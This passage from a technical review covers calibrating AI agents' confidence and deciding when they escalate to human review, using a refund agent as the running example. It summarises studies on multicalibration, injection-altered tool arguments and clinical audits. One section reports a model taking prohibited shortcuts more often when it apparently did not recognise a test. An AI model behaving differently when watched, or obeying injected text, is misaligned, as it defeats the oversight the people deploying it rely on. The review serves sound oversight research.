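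To form clusters, the researchers turned each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compressed each embedding to 20 numbers and grouped questions with similar numbers and confidence scores. For the other approach, they proposed asking a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt is ambiguous, but in the experiments the model chose from a list of categories that a language model had helped to draw up.

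They tested the categories on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and measured calibration within each question's true subject, so the results include the effect of wrongly assigned categories. The table shows the typical bias in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared bias. The last column applies the same calculation to the average over all 16 subjects.

| Method | Law | Medicine | Religion | All 16 subjects |
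|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 36 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Rescaling without groups | 10 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Basic multicalibration | 21 | 14 | 28 | 20 |
| Improved multicalibration | 9 | 8 | 25 | 15 |

Most of the improvement came from rescaling, which fits two numbers to the whole dataset and ignores groups. The basic correction algorithm did worse than rescaling because it fitted chance patterns in small cells. The improved version corrects all scores above or below a given level together, instead of one narrow interval at a time, so its cells are larger. It also rescales scores instead of shifting them, and stops when the error on separate data no longer falls. In a comparison using clusters, the larger cells accounted for most of the gain over the basic algorithm. They also suit an escalation rule, because the agent acts on every request that scores above its threshold.

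### Groups based on the person

Groups made a much bigger difference in Liu and Wu's biography experiment (*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, 2024). They had two small language models write biographies of 8,541 people and split the text into separate claims. An automated system checked each claim against Wikipedia. Each claim's confidence score was the share of four additional biographies of the same person that supported it.

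Liu and Wu took five attributes from Wikidata, a public database: gender, region of nationality, whether the person plays professional sport, whether they have a film-database entry, and how many facts Wikidata records about them. They formed 77 groups from single attributes and pairs of attributes. The table shows the typical bias (as before, the square root of the average squared bias) in percentage points for the 206,620 claims by one model, Llama 2 7B Chat.

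| Method | Uses groups | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | No | 57 | 65 |
| Average accuracy at each score level | No | 9 | 28 |
| Basic multicalibration | Yes | 2 | 12 |
| Logistic regression | No | 1.5 | 24 |
| Logistic regression with a constant for each group | Yes | 1.2 | 8 |

Logistic regression without groups looked almost perfect overall but was off by 24 points in the worst group, people from Europe or the Middle East with few recorded facts. Adding a constant for each group, which in theory guarantees only multiaccuracy, reduced that error to 8 points.

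The five groups that improved most all consisted of people with few recorded facts. A retailer that grouped people only by gender and nationality could have missed this pattern. For refunds, a similar group might be products that customers rarely return, because the agent has few similar cases to draw on.

Some of the measured bias may come from the labels, though. Wikipedia probably has less information about these people, so the checker could mark true claims as unsupported. Claims from the same biography are also related, so the 206,620 claims provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent examples.

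Liu and Wu also used conformal methods to select claims so that, with a chosen probability, every claim left in a biography was correct. Each biography counts as one example in this setting, and the gains from using groups were smaller. With a 90% target and the other model, Mistral 7B Instruct, a regression with group terms cut the average gap to the target from 7.3 to 1.7 percentage points in the five groups that improved most, but the gap rose from 2.0 to 3.0 points in the five that worsened most. In a smaller dataset of 683 people, using groups made almost no difference, perhaps because only 546 biographies were available to set the thresholds.

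### Groups based on how the model reasoned

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives two reasons for listing a group. A group is externally important if people need the score to be reliable there, as with medical questions, and internally important if it reveals errors that the existing groups miss.

Their internally important groups come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Another model answers questions about this reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. This happens before anyone acts on the answer, so a rule for escalating to human review could use the same method.

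One result shows why these groups help. After multicalibration by topic, the model's answers to computer-security questions with scores between 0.70 and 0.80 looked well calibrated, with average confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% (17 of 34) when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% (48 of 53) for the rest. The gap is large, although the sample is small.

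Fedorova and colleagues tested the method with the model Qwen3-8B on four question-answering datasets. The table shows the average squared error on new questions.

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

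Adding reasoning groups to topic groups reduced the error by 4.5% to 15.0%. On three datasets, reasoning groups alone did nearly as well as the two combined. Reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, because the score tended to be too high after uncertain reasoning, regardless of topic. The groups can be useful even if the written reasoning doesn't show how the model reached its answer, as long as features of the reasoning continue to predict errors.

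Adding a group can also make the score less accurate. In an example adapted from Fedorova and colleagues, three equally common types of request have success rates of 100%, 0% and 60%, and scores of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.20. If the only group contains the first two types, the algorithm corrects their scores to 1.00 and 0. If "all requests" is also a group, the algorithm first corrects the largest bias, which is now that of the first and third types combined. It raises both scores to 0.80, the average success rate of the two types. The first two types then have the same score and belong to the same groups, so no later correction can give them different scores.

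Researchers have also tried groups for code. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, studied four multicalibration methods that take account of a problem's complexity, the length of the code and the programming language. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (2026) used more than 24 million interactions in code editors to test whether confidence predicts which suggestions developers accept. A single calibration did not consistently help, but calibrating for each developer could help with enough data on that person. But a suggestion that a developer accepts is not necessarily correct, and most of the retailer's customers probably request too few refunds to calibrate for each customer separately.

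### Letting an algorithm find the groups

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that many engineers at Meta struggled to define relevant groups. Its algorithm, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as language, order value and the age of the customer's account. It uses gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. Each tree sorts requests by a series of questions, such as "Is the order over $800?", and the requests that reach the same endpoint, called a leaf, form a group.

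MCGrad also gives the trees the current confidence score as a feature. A leaf can then be "non-English, over $800 and scored above 0.90", which combines a group with a confidence level. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. It fits trees to the errors of the current score, using the features and the score itself.
2. It adds the trees' corrections to the score on the log-odds scale and multiplies the result by a constant, usually close to 1.
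3. It repeats the process with the new score as a feature, because the corrections may have created biases at the new score levels.
4. It stops when the loss on separate validation data no longer falls. If the first round doesn't help, the original score stays unchanged.

If another round would not change the score, the trees can find no further pattern in the errors, and the score is multicalibrated for every group the trees can define. With limited data, this holds only approximately.

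Small groups may still not be corrected separately, because MCGrad's default settings set a minimum leaf size. A leaf needs at least 160 examples, and the sum of p(1 − p) over those examples must be at least 20. At a score of 0.95, each example contributes 0.0475, so a leaf needs 422 examples. At 0.98, it needs 1,021. With only 400 labelled non-English requests, the retailer could not correct that group separately at the high scores where the agent acts alone. It could relax the settings, but the trees would then be more likely to fit chance patterns.

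Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with three other methods on 11 datasets of tabular records, such as census and credit data. Each method started from a simple logistic regression. Both columns of results show the average reduction in the worst group's calibration error, the first for a large collection of automatically generated groups and the second for a short list of groups for each dataset.

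| Method | Generated groups | Listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Boosted trees with listed groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression, no groups | 9.6% | 16% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets for the generated groups, but on only 5 of the 11 for the listed groups. A retailer that uses MCGrad should still check each group it has promised to protect.

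The error measure also gives more weight to bias in large groups, because it divides the bias by the variation expected from chance, which is smaller in larger groups. At a score of 0.95, a bias of 1 percentage point across 10,000 requests counts as 4.6, while a bias of 5 points across 100 requests counts as 2.3. Yet the larger bias could matter more to the small group's customers.

Meta had 27 models in use that were already calibrated with Platt scaling, a standard method that doesn't use groups. In live tests, MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them, and Meta switched to it for those. On a second platform, MCGrad reduced the overall calibration error for 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%. But in the worst tenth of cases, the calibration error rose by at least 7.6%. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and traced most of the problems to mistakes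 in how engineers set up the training and test data.

These results show that multicalibration can work at large scale, but they don't directly cover the refund agent. The second platform's results measure overall performance, not the error in each group. Tax and colleagues also didn't test MCGrad on text, although they suggest it could use embeddings as features.

### When ordinary training is enough

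Multicalibration may be unnecessary if the score is already reliable. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and text data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset. On the tabular data, the algorithms did not reduce the worst group's calibration error for simple neural networks. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated in the groups too.

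Multicalibration helped more with models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, and with large image and language models, though the largest language model had 90 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The results depended heavily on the multicalibration algorithms' settings. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which have no settings to tune, sometimes did nearly as well.

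The repair also uses data that could have trained the model. A neural network often fits its training examples so closely that its predictions on them show hardly any bias. The algorithm therefore needs examples the network hasn't trained on to find the biases that will appear in use. Hansen and colleagues tried setting aside between 5% and 100% of the training data for this, and found it hard to identify the best share.

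This trade-off is less severe for a retailer that rents its agent, because the retailer doesn't train the model. But the retailer also has less reason to expect good calibration from the start. Hansen and colleagues measured calibration on the same outcomes they trained their models to predict, but nobody trained a rented model's stated confidence to predict whether this retailer's refunds are correct. The result for ordinary training becomes more relevant if the retailer trains its own verifier on labelled refunds.

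Tax and colleagues say their findings contradict those of Hansen and colleagues, since isotonic regression performed far worse than MCGrad in their tests. But the studies differ in several ways. The MCGrad benchmark used a different error measure and started from logistic regression, which may leave more bias to remove than a neural network does. The retailer could start with a calibration method that ignores groups, measure the bias in each listed group on new examples, and multicalibrate only if the remaining bias is too large.

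### Traits the retailer cannot see

Some traits that matter are not in the retailer's records. For example, customers with dyslexia may write messages that the agent often misreads. A multicalibrated score is reliable for them only if the agent is right equally often for customers with and without dyslexia when their requests have the same score and recorded features. The retailer can't verify this from its records. It could invite customers to disclose whether they have dyslexia and then check the agent's accuracy on a sample of their requests, although customers who disclose this may differ from those who don't.

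The retailer could also have a model guess the trait from the message, but the guarantee then covers the requests that the model labels, not the people who have the trait. Suppose the limit on unreviewed errors is α for the labelled group. Let P(L) be that group's share of all requests, P(g) the true group's share and m the fraction of the true group that the model misses. The error rate in the true group is then at most

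α × P(L) / P(g) + m.

The first term assumes that all the errors in the labelled group fall on true members, and the second assumes an error on every true member that the model misses. Even with a good language detector, the error rate in the true group can be far above the limit for the labelled group. If a detector labels 500 requests as non-English, but 50 of them are in English and it misses 50 others that are not, a 2% limit allows 10 errors among the labelled requests. With errors on all 50 missed requests as well, the true group of 500 could have 60 errors, or 12%.

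That is the worst case, and the MMLU results suggest imperfect labels can still be useful. The retailer should use the same language detector for its labelled examples and for new requests. If staff identify the language of past requests by hand and a detector does it for new ones, the retailer sets the threshold on one group and applies it to another.

Other groups, such as fraudulent requests, can be identified only after the decision. The retailer can look for groups it can recognise before deciding that contain most of these requests. Suppose 240 of the month's 300 fraudulent requests are among 800 requests from new accounts with a changed delivery address. A stricter threshold for those 800 would reduce wrong payments on most fraudulent requests without sending many other requests to staff. The other 60 fraudulent requests would have no specific protection.

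### Who should decide the list

Engineers can search the data for internally important groups, which make a score more accurate. Data can't show which customers deserve a guarantee, so the people responsible for the agent's effects on customers can choose the externally important groups. Hansen and colleagues chose groups for which a miscalibrated predictor could be seen as discriminating, including racial groups in income data and comments that mention Muslims. The retailer could also consult customers and the staff who handle complaints, who may know of failures missing from its records. It will have to review the list of groups from time to time, because laws and company policies change.

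If each group has its own threshold, a longer list requires more labelled examples, because each group needs enough of its own. The retailer should settle the list before it looks at the examples that set the thresholds. Otherwise, it could drop a group because its error rate looks bad, or add one whose high error rate was partly due to chance. It can search for groups with high error rates in a separate sample.

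The choice of groups also affects whether an agent appears safe. A company that sells refund agents would benefit from a short list of broad groups, because failures in a smaller group, such as requests in Portuguese, can go unnoticed within a broad one. The retailer should therefore not let the seller choose the groups.

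## Trials of escalation rules on AI agents

In 2026, four research teams published studies of when AI agents escalate or should escalate. Only one study guaranteed a separate error limit for each group. Its groups were types of argument in a tool call, such as the account that receives a payment, rather than types of customer or request.

### Letting the model decide

The simplest escalation rule is to instruct the agent to ask a person when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight language models decide when to escalate, using records of human decisions from five domains: hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments, film ratings and a survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. For each case, a model made a prediction, such as whether a guest would cancel, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

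The prompt also included a statistic about similar cases, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this figure and plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They then fitted a straight line and took the accuracy at which a model escalates half the time as its implicit threshold. The last column of the table shows how many times worse an error would have to be than a review for that threshold to be right.

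| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

The last two models escalate more than half the time even when the fitted accuracy is 100%. The table leaves out the accident survey, where the six models tested escalated 68% to 98% of cases. Neither size nor design predicted a model's threshold. The two GPT-5 models' thresholds differ by 38 points, so a retailer that switched between them could get very different error rates from the same instructions. GPT-5-mini's threshold is far below the 95% that is appropriate given the retailer's costs.

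The researchers then removed the statistic and calculated the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But it was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

Better prompts helped to some extent. When an error costs four times as much as a review, the confidence threshold for acting should be 75%. When the prompt didn't mention costs, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating in 62.0% of cases. Stating the cost ratio raised this to 63.9%, and letting the model reason at length as well raised it to 78.8%. The same two changes raised GPT-5-mini's score from 64.7% to 87.1%.

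Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected cost before deciding made its choices almost perfect, even on film ratings, which it had not trained on. However, the model was reading its accuracy from the prompt. When the prompt left this out, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Refund requests don't come with an accuracy figure, so the retailer still needs a calibrated score. Once it has one, a line of code can compare that score with the threshold.

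Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) take this approach to content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They train a second model to predict whether a language model's verdict is correct, using the probabilities of the language model's possible answers, its stated confidence and any report of missing evidence or an unclear policy. Verdicts that score below a threshold go to human reviewers. The same threshold applies to all content and is chosen to minimise cost on held-out data. They estimate that a review costs 64% as much as an error, which implies a threshold of 0.36 if the scores are calibrated. But their cost formula, as written, counts the saving from each caught error twice, which raises the threshold to 0.68 and would send more content to reviewers than necessary.

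### One limit for every action on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a smartphone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model called the Guardian scores the risk that it is harmful, for example because it pays the wrong person. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, cancels the action, sends it to the user for confirmation or returns it to the agent to reconsider.

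The threshold comes from the same formula as for refunds, but it sets a maximum risk instead of a minimum confidence. The researchers set a limit of 5% and tested the Guardian on 1,075 held-out actions. It let through 967 (90%), of which 26 were harmful. Those 26 were 2.42% of all proposed actions, less than half the limit.

Feng and colleagues say a 1% limit means that, on average, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But the formula limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, which corresponds to the unreviewed-error rate. The difference was small in this test, because 26 is 2.7% of 967, but would be larger if the Guardian stopped most actions.

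The guarantee also covers only the Guardian's decisions. Adding the Diagnostician at the same threshold raised the share of actions carried out to 93.3% and the rate of harmful ones to 5.67%, which is above the limit. If both results come from the same 1,075 actions, the Diagnostician increased the number of actions carried out by 36 and the number of harmful ones by 35. A retailer would have the same problem if it let a second model overrule some escalations. To keep the guarantee, the retailer would have to set the threshold using errors counted after the second model's decision, and make sure a stricter threshold can never increase those errors.

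The limit also applies to actions, not whole tasks. The reported running times suggest about five steps per task, so a 5% limit could allow a harmful action in up to a quarter of tasks.

Feng and colleagues use one threshold for all apps and all types of harm. They suggest weighting the calibration examples so that the mix of apps matches the mix in use, but this corrects only the average. Harmful actions could still be much more common in payment apps than in maps. Their new test set, Phone-Harm, has 150 harmful tasks, split equally between harmful user requests, misleading on-screen text and the agent's own mistakes. This split could reveal some differences of this kind, but the main results combine all three categories.

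The guarantee doesn't apply to Phone-Harm, because its tasks come from outside the calibration data. On the harmful tasks, 4.37% of steps with CORA were harmful and went ahead, slightly more than the 3.58% for the AutoGLM agent without CORA. The researchers consider this a better trade-off because CORA's "goal achievement rate" was 80%, against 44% for AutoGLM. But they define that rate as the share of steps carried out, so it doesn't measure how many goals the agent achieved.

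### A limit for each kind of argument

A call to a refund tool might contain an account number, an amount and a message to the customer. A customer's email may reasonably influence the message, but it should never determine the account. Rahman and colleagues therefore sort arguments into roles, such as target (who or what receives the action), credential, command and content, and give each role its own limit. An error occurs when the system lets through a value that untrusted text changed against the user's wishes. Each argument has only one role, which is available when the system makes its decision.

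Each argument's risk score is its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. Conformal risk control sets a threshold for each role from that role's examples. If an argument scores above its threshold, the system restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise blocks the argument or escalates.

The researchers prove that a controller that sees only the overall error rate cannot guarantee a limit for a rare role unless it makes the overall limit much stricter. Applied to refunds, the proof goes as follows:

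1. Suppose every call has ten arguments, one of which is the account. In 10% of calls, untrusted text has changed exactly one argument.
2. In situation A, the changed argument is always part of the message. In situation B, it is always the account. Risk scores have the same distribution in both situations.
3. The controller learns only each call's score and the fraction of its arguments that are wrong. This information is the same in A and B, so the controller makes the same decisions in both. Suppose it lets through half of the calls with a changed argument.
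4. Errors then make up 0.5% of all arguments in both situations. But no accounts are wrong in A, while 5% are wrong in B.

To keep wrong accounts at or below 1% in B, the controller has to keep the overall rate at or below 0.1%. Because it can't distinguish A from B, it has to be just as strict in A, where the accounts were never at risk. The α/s inequality already showed that errors can concentrate in a small group. This proof also shows that a controller without role labels can't detect whether they do.

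The result depends on what the controller records, not on how many thresholds it uses. Even a single threshold could protect the accounts if the retailer recorded account errors separately and tested the threshold on them.

### Results and costs of the role limits

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of six models doing tasks in banking, office software, Slack and travel. The table compares an overall limit of 10% with a limit of 1% for targets. The last two columns show the share of tasks completed under the role limits. The first of these is for a system that rejects any call with a flagged argument, and the second is for one that restores trusted values.

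| Model | Wrong targets, no control | Wrong targets, overall limit | Wrong targets, role limits | Completed, rejecting calls | Completed, restoring values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 14.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.7% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 28.9% |
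| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 19.9% |

This comparison favours the role limits, because the overall limit is ten times as lenient. A fairer test calibrated several single-threshold methods to the same 1% limit on targets. They either exceeded it, with up to 21.2% of targets wrong, or became so strict that one model completed only 0.4% of its tasks. Separate thresholds limited the average rate of wrong targets to at most 0.3% for every model and completed 9.4% to 14.9% of tasks.

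The risk score in these two tests used the attacker's own text, which a real system would not have. The practical score separates changed arguments from unchanged ones less well. With that score and a limit of 2%, the rate of wrong targets was at most 0.2% for every model.

The role limits caused a large loss of useful work. With the practical score and no controls, the six models completed an average of 35.1% of tasks. With role limits, they completed 9.9% if the system rejected flagged calls and 25.2% if it restored trusted values. With the overall limit, they completed 27.4% and 35.0%, respectively. The role limits also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless arguments. All of these figures are estimates from recorded runs, in which the agent could not try again after a block. Small samples probably account for part of the loss. Each model had between 145 and 531 target arguments for calibration,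 so a 1% limit allowed between zero and four errors among them.

Separate thresholds contributed more to the method's reliability than the conformal formula did. The researchers kept the thresholds fixed and tested them under eight new conditions, such as a different model. A single conformal threshold met a 2% limit on targets 57.5% of the time. Separate thresholds met it every time, with or without the conformal correction. No guarantee covers this result, because the new conditions differed from those used for calibration.

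The limit applies to all target arguments, including those that nobody tried to change. In the tests, attackers tried to change about 91% of target arguments. If they tried to change only one in 200, a system could let every attack through and still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues point out that calibrating only on attacked arguments avoids this, because it limits the share of attacks that succeed, however rare attacks are.

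Credentials were too rare to have their own error limit. A 1% limit requires 99 examples, but a calibration set contained at most 22 credentials and sometimes none. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. They observed no credential errors, but the guarantee covers only the pool as a whole. If credentials made up 3% of the pool, a 1% error rate across the pool could correspond to a 33% error rate for credentials. The six models together supplied only about 91 credential examples, enough to support a limit of about 3% with 95% confidence.

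The researchers can also guarantee, with high probability, that all the limits hold at once for the pool and the roles with enough examples. They divide the permitted chance of failure among the roles. Trying many thresholds needs no further correction, because raising the risk threshold can only let more errors through. This guarantee assumes that the arguments in a role are independent, which may not be true when several come from the same run.

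### Testing a review policy on clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues set a target for the agent and its reviewers together. In their audits, an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The verdict can be yes, no, not enough data or medically ambiguous. Let c be the autonomous share, a the accuracy of the audits accepted without review, and h the fraction of escalated audits that reviewers get right. The reliability of the whole system is then

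R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

No reviewers took part in the study, so the researchers assumed that h is 0.90. They used half of the 750 audits to choose a confidence threshold for each of the 16 systems. For a target of 76%, they chose the threshold that required the least review among those with an estimated reliability of at least 81%. On the other half, they calculated a 95% lower bound on reliability and approved the policy only if the bound was at least 76%. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies passed with this five-point margin and 46% passed without it.

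The table shows results for the two systems with nearly equal accuracy. The number of wrong audits follows from the reported rates.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Chance that a right audit has higher confidence than a wrong one | 68% | 60% |
| Audits sent to review, second half | 111 of 375 (29.6%) | 147 of 375 (39.2%) |
| Wrong audits among those accepted | 43 of 264 (16%) | 50 of 228 (22%) |
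| Estimated reliability | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower bound on reliability | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Break-even reviewer accuracy | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The two accuracies differ by one audit out of 375. GPT-5.4 needed more review because its confidence was worse at separating right audits from wrong ones. On the second half, Sonnet 5 escalated 54% of its errors by sending 30% of its audits to review, while GPT-5.4 escalated 57% of its errors by sending 39%.

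The size of the gap depends on the set-up, though. The two systems would need review on 25.6% and 27.2% of audits if reviewers were always right, but on 29.6% and 49.9% if reviewers were right 85% of the time. A system's threshold can also move only between the confidence values it outputs, so some systems need more review than the target requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro used so few values that all its audits went to review. The two systems were also less evenly matched on the second half, where the results by verdict imply accuracies of 75% for Sonnet 5 and 69% for GPT-5.4. This difference in accuracy affects their reliability and break-even figures.

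The break-even reviewer accuracy is the lowest value of h at which a policy still passes. For Sonnet 5, the lower bound is 6.6 percentage points above the target. Each one-point drop in h lowers the bound by 0.296 points, because reviewers handle 29.6% of the audits. Reviewer accuracy can fall by 6.6/0.296, or about 22 points, from 90% to 67.7%. A hospital could compare 67.7% with its own reviewers' accuracy, but it would have to measure that accuracy on escalated audits, which are probably harder than average. One system, GLM-5.2, would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because it sent too few of its audits to review (10.9%) for them to raise its lower bound to 76%.

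A target of 76% is also modest. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, every system needed review on more than 90% of audits to reach a target of 85%.

### Results by type of audit

Chatrath and colleagues break down the agents' accuracy by verdict, which is known before the decision to escalate. These figures combine all 16 systems and cover the agents' work without any review.

| Verdict | Accuracy | Average confidence |
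|---|---|---|
| Yes | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| No | 65.7% | 89.1% |
| Not enough data | 54.4% | 83.9% |
| Medically ambiguous | 33.6% | 79.7% |

Agents were almost equally confident in "yes" and "no" verdicts, but "no" verdicts were wrong more than twice as often. Multiaccuracy over the four verdicts would rule out this bias. With one threshold for all verdicts, an accepted "no" is probably much less reliable than an accepted "yes".

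The researchers defend the single threshold by showing that, within each verdict, right audits tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Confidence is therefore useful within each verdict, but their own comparison suggests that the same threshold doesn't suit all four. They tried a rule that always sends the last two verdicts to review and applies a threshold to the others. Averaged over all systems and targets, this rule sent 48.9% of audits to review, compared with 53.0% for the single threshold. They accept that a policy using both the verdict and the confidence would do better than either rule.

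The study does not test reliability separately for each verdict, so a policy that passes at 76% reliability overall could be much less reliable for "no" verdicts.

### Which guarantees hold by subgroup

Only the role limits hold within each subgroup, and only for roles with enough examples of their own. The phone agent's limit holds on average over all actions and possible calibration samples. The audit target is an average over all audits, but it applies to the particular policy tested, with 95% confidence.

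| Study | Unit | Groups | Error controlled | Valid by subgroup? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Task (one prediction) | None | None, the study measures behaviour | No guarantee | Costs are known and fixed |
| Feng and colleagues | Action | None | Harmful actions carried out, as a share of all proposed actions | No, only on average | Actions are exchangeable, and no later step releases blocked actions |
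| Rahman and colleagues | Argument | Roles, with rare ones pooled | Changed arguments let through, as a share of all arguments in the role | Yes, but credentials only as part of a pool | Arguments in a role are exchangeable, or independent for the high-probability version |
| Chatrath and colleagues | Task (one audit) | None | Wrong audits after review, as a share of all audits | No, only on average | Audits are independent, and reviewers get 90% of escalated audits right |

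## Missing labels and changing tasks

Every guarantee so far needs labelled examples that resemble the tasks the agent will face. Such examples are hard to keep getting once the agent is deployed, because staff mostly see the tasks it escalates and because the tasks change.

### Labels from the wrong tasks

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. For example, a lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. Similarly, the retailer finds out whether the agent's proposal was right only if the request goes to staff.

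Suppose the agent acts alone on the 6,000 requests that score at least 0.95 and gets 60 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. Staff handle the other 4,000 and find that the agent's proposal was wrong in 540 cases, or 13.5%. Only the requests that staff handled have labels, so the labels would be the same if the error rate on the 6,000 unchecked requests were 10%.

Recalibrating with such labels can gradually push errors over a limit. Suppose the retailer applies the conformal formula to the 4,000 labelled requests, with a 2% limit on unreviewed errors. All of them score below the current threshold of 0.95, so the formula counts no errors at that threshold and lowers it until it has allowed 79. The agent now makes about 139 unreviewed errors a month. If 3,200 requests still go to staff, the next recalibration allows another 63. This brings the total to 202, above the limit of 200 for 10,000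 requests.

Complaints don't make up for the missing labels, because customers who receive money by mistake rarely report it and some groups complain less than others. If half of English-speaking customers complain about a wrong refusal but only a fifth of other customers do, a wrong-refusal rate of 2% for English speakers produces the same share of complaints as a rate of 5% for the others.

Statisticians can correct for unrepresentative labels by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of case. For this correction, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that whether a case has a label depends only on recorded information, and that every kind of case has some chance of getting one. The first assumption fails when labels come from complaints, because complaints depend on the outcome. It also fails if staff pick out requests using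 information they don't record, a problem that *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines.

A fixed threshold fails the second condition because a request that scores 0.97 never gets a label, and no weight can make up for that. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that the standard corrections often fail even when no information is hidden.

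### Reviewing some confident cases at random

The retailer can meet both conditions by sending staff a random 5% of the requests the agent would handle alone, or about 300 of 6,000 a month. Each request has a 1 in 20 chance of review, so each error staff find counts as 20. Three errors among the 300 would give an estimate of 60 among the 6,000.

This method, inverse-probability weighting, is right on average because each error has a 1 in 20 chance of counting as 20 errors and otherwise counts as zero. A single month's estimate is still rough, with a standard deviation of 34 if the true number of errors is 60.

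Random review also checks the agent on real work. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In a tentative experiment described in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the model took a prohibited or unintended shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. If the retailer draws its sample after the agent has proposed an action, the agent can't identify in advance which requests staff will check.

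### An escalation rule that learns from random reviews

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* builds random review into the escalation rule. The agent can ask for "support", which may be a person's help, a tool or more information. The rule aims to limit the missed-support error, which is the fraction of tasks the agent handles alone, out of those that support would have improved.

Suppose review would improve the outcome of 600 requests a month, and the agent acts alone on 60 of them. The missed-support error is then 10%. If reviewers are always right, those 60 requests are also all of the agent's unreviewed errors. The unreviewed-error rate is therefore 0.6% (60 of 10,000 total requests), and the selective error is 1% (60 of the 6,000 requests the agent handles alone).

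The paper proves that the best rule escalates a request when the chance that human review will help is above a cutoff. If reviewers are always right, that chance is 1 − p(x), so the rule is the usual confidence threshold. The two rules differ when reviewers make mistakes, because escalating a request doesn't help if the reviewer would also get it wrong.

In practice, nobody knows this chance exactly. The algorithm uses an estimate s and adjusts the cutoff λ as it goes:

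1. If s is at least λ, the agent escalates.
2. If s is below λ, the agent still escalates with a small probability μ. Otherwise it acts alone, and λ stays the same.
3. After an escalation, the retailer checks whether review improved the outcome. If it didn't, λ stays the same.
4. If review helped and s was at least λ, then λ rises by ηα, where α is the target for the missed-support error and η sets the step size. The agent will escalate slightly less.
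5. If review helped and s was below λ, then λ falls by (η/μ) × (1 − μ − α). The agent will escalate more.

With α = 0.10, μ = 0.05 and η = 0.001, each rise is 0.0001 and each fall is 0.017, or 170 times as much. The falls are larger because dividing by μ applies the inverse-probability weight. Suppose about 63 of the 600 requests that review would improve are below the cutoff. Random review finds about 3 of them and misses 60. The 3 falls and 537 rises almost exactly cancel, so the cutoff settles where the agent misses 10% of the 600.

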